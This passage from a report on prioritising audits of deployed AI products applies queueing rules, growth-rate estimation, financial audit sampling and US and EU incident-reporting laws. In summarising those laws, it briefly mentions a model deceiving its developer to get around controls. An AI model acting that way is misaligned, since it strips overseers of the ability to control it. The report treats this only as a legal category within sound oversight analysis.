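The order is B, A, C. Ranking by volume would give A, B, C, and ranking by growth rate would give C, B, A. Ranking by weekly increase would leave A and B roughly tied, since each is adding about a million uses a week.

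B would win if its yield were more than 1.4 times A's, so the auditors don't need precise estimates to choose it. C would need more than nine times A's yield to beat A.

A deployment's yield also depends on what the developer gives the auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. Queries and network size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a misleading response. In some cases, more of one resource could make up for less of another.

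These audits were simulated, so the results don't measure the yield of audits by people. They do suggest that a planner should find out what access the auditors will have before estimating a yield. In the example, A would take priority if better access raised its yield above 7.1%. Restrictions can lower the yield. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, three researchers worked for six days and couldn't query the main model involved.

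If auditors have only a rough risk label for a deployment, they can use the average yield of deployments with that label. Suppose 30% of the deployments that a quick check labels "high risk" have a yield of 20%, and the rest have a yield of 2%. The planner should then use 7.4% for any deployment with that label. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) applies similar reasoning to queues in which software predicts each job's type and sometimes gets it wrong.

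### Choosing who goes first

Now suppose the auditors will examine both A and B, and only the order is undecided. Whichever goes second gets its fix in week 8 instead of week 4, so only the uses between those weeks matter. A has about 425 million of them and B has about 70 million. Multiplied by the yields, that is about 8.5 million expected flawed uses if A goes second and about 7.0 million if B does. A should therefore go first, although B was the better choice when the auditors had time for only one.

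The difference comes from how long the other deployment has to wait. When there is only one audit, the deployment that misses out keeps its flaw until week 52. When there are two, it keeps the flaw only until week 8. Other waits fall in between:

| The other deployment keeps its flaw until | A's uses from week 4 | B's uses from week 4 | B goes first if its yield exceeds A's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
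| Week 8 | 425 million | 70 million | 6.0 |
| Week 12 | 867 million | 171 million | 5.1 |
| Week 16 | 1.33 billion | 312 million | 4.3 |
| Week 26 | 2.56 billion | 920 million | 2.8 |
| Week 52 | 6.41 billion | 4.56 billion | 1.4 |

B's yield is five times A's, so B should be audited first if the second fix would arrive later than about week 12. The longer the wait, the more growth matters, because a growing deployment has more of its uses in the later weeks.

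Adding C to the queue makes the cost of ranking by growth rate clearer. If each audit takes four weeks, the three fixes arrive in weeks 4, 8 and 12. The table compares three of the six possible orders with an ideal in which all three fixes arrive in week 4:

| Order | Extra flawed uses on average |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (highest volume first) | 8.1 million |
| B, A, C (the best order for a single audit) | 9.5 million |
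| C, B, A (highest growth rate first) | 24.4 million |

The first order is the best of the six. Ranking by growth rate does three times as badly because it delays A's audit to audit C sooner, even though C has few users so far. C's growth makes its audit valuable, but the audit can wait, since doing it last adds only about a million expected flawed uses, or 1.5% of the audit's value.

That is true only if the wait is short compared with the time the deployment takes to grow. The number of exposed copies of OpenClaw doubled in less than two days, so an audit after a four-week wait would have missed most of the growth.

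### Priority rules from queueing theory

Operations researchers have studied similar choices since the 1950s. Their best-known result, Smith's rule, applies to a fixed list of jobs where each job's weekly cost of delay stays constant. The next job should be the one with the highest ratio of weekly delay cost to the time the job takes. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) states that an order minimises the total cost if and only if this ratio never rises from one job to the next. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) explains that this is also called the *cμ* rule, where *c* is the cost of delay per unit of time and *μ* is the rate at which the job gets done.

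The length of an audit can change which one should go first. Suppose an audit of B takes two weeks, while an audit of A still takes four. Putting B first delays A's fix from week 4 to week 6, which adds 4.2 million expected flawed uses. Putting A first delays B's fix from week 2 to week 6, which adds 5.9 million, so B should now go first.

Many queues are too long for everyone to reach the front. Social media companies, for example, have far more suspicious posts than their reviewers can check. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard rules for such work. The *cμ* rule ranks posts by the harm they are doing now, and the *cμ*/*θ* rule ranks them by the harm they are expected to do from now on, where *θ* is the rate at which jobs leave the queue without anyone handling them. If a flawed product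 has a million uses a week and there is a 5% chance each week that its developer withdraws it, it has 20 million expected uses left.

The two rules roughly correspond to the two choices in the example. Ranking deployments by current harm is reasonable when every deployment in the queue will be audited soon, but ranking them by expected remaining harm is better when one that misses its turn may never get another.

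Gocmen and colleagues use a simple example to show that both rules can fail if future use is uncertain. Each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers can handle one item. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then cause no more harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video has higher current harm than a text post (3 against 2) and higher expected total harm (15 against 10), so both rules always review the new video. The text posts pile up and cause 10 units of harm per period.

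It is better to wait one period to see whether the video goes viral. Reviewers then review the video if it does and a text post if it doesn't. By my calculation from the paper's figures, this lowers the average cost to 8 per period, because reviewers no longer spend time on videos that would have faded.

To turn this into a general rule, Gocmen and colleagues limit how much a post's future views can count. Skipping a post now doesn't commit the reviewers to letting it run forever, since they can still review it later. The cost of skipping it is therefore no more than the harm it does in the meantime plus the price of a later review. A practical version of their score is:

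score = chance that the post breaks the rules × (views in the last period + predicted future views, up to a cap)

They tested this score on the daily views of 14,041 real YouTube videos, assigning each video a randomly generated chance of breaking the rules. The score led to at least 3.6% fewer views of rule-breaking videos than the two standard approaches, and it could match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

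A cap would help auditors with products like C, whose predicted exposure depends heavily on an unknown ceiling. Waiting four weeks to see whether C keeps growing would reduce the audit's value by about 250,000 expected flawed uses, or 0.4%. If C's growth stalls, the auditors can examine something else. The gain may be smaller than for videos, because reviewers can remove a post quickly, while an audit takes weeks and the developer must then fix the flaw.

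Auditors shouldn't wait when they already know that use is about to rise. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) gives the example of jobs that carry no penalty for delay until a deadline and a large one afterwards. A rule based on the current penalty gives such a job priority only after it has missed the deadline. Similarly, if a company plans to switch on an AI feature for all its customers, auditors should examine the feature before then.

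Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LookAhead*, worked out how far ahead to look in a simple case. Their queue has one server and two types of job, one whose cost of delay can grow while it waits and one whose cost of delay stays constant. The best policy of the kind they studied ranks jobs of the first type by their expected cost of delay at a random later time. That time is on average 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) ahead, where *μ* is the rate at which the server could complete jobs of the first type and *λ* is the rate at which they arrive. If auditors could complete five audits of growing products a year and two such products arrived each year, the average would be four months. If four arrived, it would be a year.

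In the example, A has about 2 million expected flawed uses a week and B has about 1 million, so ranking by current figures puts A first. B's figure passes A's in a little over eight weeks, so a planner who looks at least nine weeks ahead would put B first. A busier audit body should therefore give more weight to growth.

But no single score always gives the best order. Rothkopf and Smith (1984), in *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, proved that ranking a fixed list of jobs by a simple score is always optimal for only two kinds of delay cost: linear functions and a particular class of exponential functions. Growth that levels off fits neither. Recalculating the scores as time passes doesn't solve the problem, according to *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices*. For a short list, a planner can instead compare every order directly.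 Ten audits have about 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can check quickly.

### Severity and harms that multiply

So far, every flawed use has counted as equally harmful. If C can send money or delete files, its flawed uses may be much worse. An audit of B prevents about 6.6 times as many flawed uses as an audit of C, so a lone audit should go to C if its flawed uses are at least seven times as harmful as B's. If A and C are both audited and the second fix arrives four weeks after the first, C should go first only if its flawed uses are about 34 times as harmful as A's.

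Meta combines similar factors when it decides which posts its staff should review first. It considers how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post and how likely the post is to break the rules, according to Meta's *How Meta prioritizes content for review*. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the formula behind the company's measure of a review's value:

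integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant gives a severe post some priority even if hardly anyone is likely to see it. A similar constant could help rank unreleased models, which would otherwise score zero. Suppose an unreleased model has an audit yield of 10% and its flaws would be 100 times as harmful per use as those of A, B and C. Adding 50 million uses to every system's exposure would make auditing this model worth as much as preventing 500 million ordinary flawed uses. B's value would be 461 million, so the unreleased model would come first. The constant barely changes the scores of A and B, which already have billions of future uses.

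The constant reflects a judgement about how much weight to give rare but severe harms, and a planner should state it openly. Estimating severity well also matters. In an 11-day trial, Avadhanula and colleagues tested a system that continually updated how much to trust each of Meta's risk models. It raised the integrity value of reviewed posts by 13% with the same number of reviewers, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%.

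Harms that multiply need another term. If *R*, the average number of further harms that each one causes, is below 1, the planner can multiply an audit's value by the average length of a chain:

value of an audit = audit yield × harm per flawed use × future exposure × 1 / (1 − *R*)

If only C's harms multiply, C overtakes B for a single audit once *R* reaches about 0.85. C would need an *R* of about 0.97 to go ahead of A in the queue.

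The formula doesn't work if *R* is 1 or more, because the harm can keep growing even if the deployment gains no new users. In that case, the planner would need an epidemic model.

### Size-weighted sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors have long given more attention to larger items. In monetary unit sampling, every dollar in an account has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the item that contains the selected dollar. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. The FRC's British audit standard *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) notes that this method directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the number of items the auditor must examine.

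The AI equivalent would be to draw a use at random and audit the deployment it came from. If the draw were weighted by current volume, it would select A about 91% of the time, B 9% and C less than 0.1%. If it were weighted by future exposure over 52 weeks, the chances would be 55%, 39% and 6%.

Future exposure is a better measure than current volume for preventing harm, because current volume doesn't limit how many flawed uses can follow. The US Government Accountability Office's manual (GAO, 2026) generally recommends monetary unit sampling only if the error in an item can't exceed the selected amount. An invoice recorded at $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, but a deployment with 100,000 uses this week can have hundreds of millions of flawed uses over the next year. Financial auditors also usually examine a period that has already ended, whereas a safety audit protects people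 who haven't used the product yet.

Volume is still the right measure for estimating how common flawed uses are today. To estimate how often users see harmful posts, Facebook (2019) samples posts in proportion to their views, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to be in the sample as a post seen once.

Some financial regulators also consider changes in size. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, selects most of the audits it reviews by risk. Its *Basics of Inspections* lists "market-capitalization size and/or changes" among the risk factors, along with industry developments and a firm's inspection history. The board picks the rest at random so that firms can't predict them. It inspects every year the firms that audit more than 100 companies, and generally inspects the others at least once every three years.

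An AI audit body could examine the highest-ranked deployments and a random selection of the rest. GAO describes an auditor who tests every inventory item worth more than $10 million and a sample of the others. If the auditor tested only the large items, they couldn't draw conclusions about the rest. For the same reason, an audit body that examined only the highest-ranked deployments couldn't tell whether the others were safe or whether its estimates of audit yield were right.

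Random audits can take a lot of staff time if serious flaws are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes testing whether a company's staff understand the research its AI systems produce, recommends choosing some audits at random. If a quarter of all audits would reveal a failure, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one. If only one in 20 would, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Few audit bodies could carry out 90 thorough audits, so they may have to rely on quick automated checks for most of the random share.

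## Measuring growth, and guarding the ranking against error and manipulation

The allocation rule requires a growth rate for every deployment, which auditors have to estimate from counts of users or uses. For small deployments, those counts vary so much by chance that a ranking by growth rate will mostly pick out deployments whose counts happened to rise.

### Why small deployments come out on top

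Suppose a deployment had 100 users last week and 130 this week. Its weekly log growth, the natural logarithm of 130/100, is 0.26. If the two counts are independent and vary as random arrivals do, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is:

standard error = √(1/100 + 1/130) ≈ 0.13

The 95% interval for weekly growth runs from about zero to nearly 70%. A rise from 100,000 to 130,000 is also 30%, but its interval runs only from 29% to 31%.

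Ranking makes the problem worse because it selects the most extreme results. Among 1,000 deployments that average 100 users a week and aren't growing, the top-ranked one will typically seem to have grown by about 58% in a week, and there is roughly an 87% chance that at least one will seem to have grown by more than 50%. If each averaged 10,000 users a week, the top-ranked one would seem to have grown by only about 5%.

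These calculations assume independent counts, but real counts aren't quite independent. They vary less when the same people come back every week, and more when people join in groups. For a homework assistant whose pupils join in classes of 25, the standard error would be five times as large.

Forecasting magnifies errors in the measured growth rate. If the rate is too high by one standard error of 0.13 and auditors project it forward 26 weeks, they will overestimate the final volume about 30-fold.

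### A minimum volume and an adjusted growth rate

The simplest remedy is to leave deployments out of the growth ranking until they reach a minimum volume. Among 1,000 deployments with at least 5,000 users each and no true growth, the one with the highest measured growth would appear to grow by about 7% a week. A fast-growing deployment would soon pass the minimum. It would go from 1,000 users to 5,000 in about six weeks if it grew by 30% a week, and in less than five days if it doubled every two days. The minimum should apply only to the growth ranking, because an agent that controls hospital equipment may deserve an audit when it has 100 users.

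The other remedy is shrinkage, which moves each measured growth rate towards the average and moves the least reliable ones furthest:

adjusted growth = average growth + *w* × (measured growth − average growth)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + standard error²)

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of true growth rates between deployments, and *w* is the weight on a deployment's own figure. Suppose that average log growth is 0.02 a week and *τ* is 0.05:

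| Users last week | Users this week | Measured growth | Weight on own figure | Adjusted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 30% | 12% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% | 93% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 10% | 99.9% | 10% |

The smallest deployment drops from first place to last. Greece's border-testing system made a similar adjustment when it had few test results for a type of traveller.

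Shrinkage can hide real growth if auditors use the wrong average. New products often grow faster than old ones, so auditors should shrink a new product's rate towards the average for products of about the same age. Measuring growth over four weeks instead of one also helps, because it cuts the error in the weekly rate to about a quarter for a deployment with steady use. But auditors would then have to wait four weeks for a first estimate, which would have been far too long for OpenClaw.

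### Who has the usage figures

Most countries legally require doctors and laboratories to report cases of certain diseases to health authorities. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish usage figures. One exception is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online search engines to publish their average monthly EU users at least every six months, as Pinsent Masons explains.

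OpenAI has therefore published a series of counts for ChatGPT search. Search Engine Land reported the first two, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) confirms that the figure of about 159 million also refers to the search feature, so it can be compared with the earlier 120.4 million.

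| Six months to | Average monthly EU users | Increase | Average growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | 11.2 million | | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 30.1 million | 5.1% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 79.1 million | 4.2% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 38.7 million | 1.1% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 26.5 million | 0.6% |

Much as in the Bass model, ChatGPT's growth rate was highest at the start, the increase in users was largest in the middle, and the number of users is highest now. A regulator watching growth would have had an early warning in March 2025, when the average number of users was just below the 45 million threshold and had nearly quadrupled in six months. The Commission designated ChatGPT 17 months later.

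The series has serious limits as a guide for auditors. OpenAI published the March 2026 figure in late April, four months after the midpoint of the period it covered. Averaging also hides recent growth. If a product's use grows at a *g* of 0.10 a week, its six-month average is about 36% of its use in the final week.

The count also includes only people who use ChatGPT's search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because the chatbot can answer without searching the web. Some of the increase may therefore come from ChatGPT searching more often rather than from new users. OpenAI warns against using the figure for anything except compliance with the Act.

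### What incident reports contain

Incident reports could help auditors find failing systems, and California and New York both have laws requiring them. California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*. Under both laws, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

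The two states ask for the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither asks how many people use the system, so an official can't tell whether five incidents came from 10,000 users or 10 million.

New York might be able to get usage figures without a new law. Large developers there must file a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* requires the statement to cover things such as owners and contact details, and lets the responsible office decide what else to require.

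Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after a loss of control or theft of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most everyday failures of deployed products wouldn't qualify. The four security-test incidents that Anthropic assessed probably wouldn't have either, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment.

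Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests, so independent auditors won't see them. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027 and New York from 2028. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help state officials connect related incidents, but a non-profit evaluator would still have to rely on what developers told it.

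The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of products but has been slower to take effect. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which accompanied draft guidance and a reporting template. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The duty to report will probably have little effect until those dates. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the chapter containing it has applied since August 2025.

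Of these laws, only the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish regular user counts, and it applies to online platforms and search engines, not to AI products in general.

### Why reports can rise when incidents don't

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share people report. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. If companies report 20% of them one month and 60% the next, reports triple from 20 to 60 although nothing has become more dangerous. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a health authority expands testing.

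New York will probably receive more reports in 2027 than in 2026 simply because its law will be in force. The number of reports also depends on how carefully developers search for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth security-test incident only after noticing that its first search had missed some transcripts. If auditors ranked developers by the number of incidents they reported, a developer could improve its position by searching less carefully.

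Auditors can reduce this problem by plotting incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they were reported. Both states' forms include the incident date. Auditors could then recognize a sudden batch of reports about old incidents as better detection, although counts for the most recent weeks would always be too low until late reports arrived. Auditors could also run the same automated tests on a similar sample of deployments every month. If the failure rate stays level while reports rise, the increase is more likely due to better reporting.

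### Splitting, timing and withholding

Companies may try to influence a ranking that decides who gets audited. A company with 60 million users could split its product into two services with 30 million each, putting both below a threshold of 45 million. Product boundaries can matter even when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. The European Commission designated WhatsApp because its Channels feature alone had reached 45 million EU users, according to the Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). Private messages didn't count towards the total.

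California and New York already guard against some kinds of splitting. They add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, and they add the computing power used for later modifications of a model to that used for its original training. An audit body could similarly combine deployments that have the same operator and the same model, even if their names differ.

Timing a launch can keep a feature below the threshold just as well as splitting can. Suppose a company launches a feature two months before the end of a six-month reporting period and it immediately has 90 million monthly users. The average for the period is only 30 million, so the feature stays below the threshold until the next count. Auditors could prevent this by asking for weekly figures and advance notice of large launches.

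A company can also understate its numbers or refuse to give any. In 2024 Telegram reported 41 million EU users, four million below the threshold, and the EU investigated whether the figure was accurate, according to DW. Telegram maintained that it was below the threshold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre worked on its own estimate, according to Prothom Alo's *Telegram could face greater EU scrutiny*. Auditors could roughly estimate the use of AI products from web traffic, app downloads and internet scans like the one that found exposed copies of OpenClaw.

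If auditors treat a missing usage count as zero, companies benefit from withholding it. Auditors should instead use the top of the plausible range until the company provides evidence for a lower figure. If outside data suggest between 2 million and 20 million uses a week, the ranking should use 20 million. This rule would be harsh on small operators who don't know their own numbers, so it should apply only where the estimate exceeds the minimum volume.

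Fines may not be enough to secure honest reporting. New York can fine a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later violations. The maximum first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. Enforcement also needs staff, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

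### What random audits add

Besides testing whether the ranking works, random audits are hard to evade, because a company can't avoid one by adjusting its user count.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes several protections against evasion. Auditors can drop a planned audit after an initial review unless they selected it at random. They prepare without telling the staff responsible, then give too little notice for anyone to learn the material before the audit.

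The rarer failures are, the more random audits it takes to find one. Seventeen random audits would almost certainly find a failure if the failure rate were 25%, but would have only about a 29% chance if it were 2%. Reaching a 99% chance at that lower rate would take 228 audits. Seventeen audits with no failures are weak evidence of safety, because at the usual 95% confidence limit they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%.

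The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue of AI products. If all 17 deployments share a model and the flaw is in that model, the 17 audits provide little more evidence than one. Auditors should therefore spread the sample across different models. They should also spread it across size groups, since most deployments are small and a simple draw would rarely include a large one.

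For rare flaws, many quick checks may be more useful than a few full audits. Suppose 2% of deployments have a serious flaw and a half-day automated check detects it half the time. Two hundred checks would take 100 auditor-days and have an 87% chance of finding at least one flaw. Five full audits of 20 days each would take the same time and have at most a 10% chance. But the checks can find only the kinds of flaw they test for, so some of the random audits should still be thorough.

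### Dividing the hours

An audit body with ten auditors might have 2,000 auditor-days a year. If a full audit takes 20 days and a quick check takes half a day, it could divide them like this:

| Type of audit | Auditor-days | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 1,260 | 63 full audits |
| Random | 340 | 12 full audits and 200 quick checks |
| Triggered by a confirmed failure | 400 | Checks after about 13 confirmed flaws |

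The ranked audits would go to the deployments with the highest expected value under the allocation rule, calculated with adjusted growth rates and cautious estimates for missing counts.

The reserve for confirmed failures has to be larger than the average need. If auditors confirm eight flaws a year on average and each leads to 30 days of checks, the average need is 240 days. A reserve of that size would run short in about 41% of years. A reserve of 400 days would run short in about 3%, provided that flaws turn up independently. The security-test incidents of 2026 came close together, so the true risk is probably higher. To keep auditors from sitting idle, the body could release part of the unused reserve each quarter for more ranked audits.

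The percentages follow from the assumed inputs, but how to divide the audits is a judgement. Nobody has tested whether 17% is the right share for random audits. An auditing body should choose a larger share if it worries most about evasion or unfamiliar flaws, and could choose a smaller one if it trusts its ranking. It also has to judge how much weight to give severe harms and how cautious to be about missing counts.

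The body could use results from the first few years to improve the split between random and ranked audits. If random audits find serious flaws about as often as ranked ones, the ranking is identifying widely used systems but not the ones most likely to be flawed, and the body should revise its estimates of audit yield. With only 12 full random audits a year, measuring the difference reliably would take several years, so the body should commit to the random share in advance. After a serious incident, there will be pressure to spend those audit days on follow-up checks, and random audits would be the easiest to cancel because nobody is waiting for their results.
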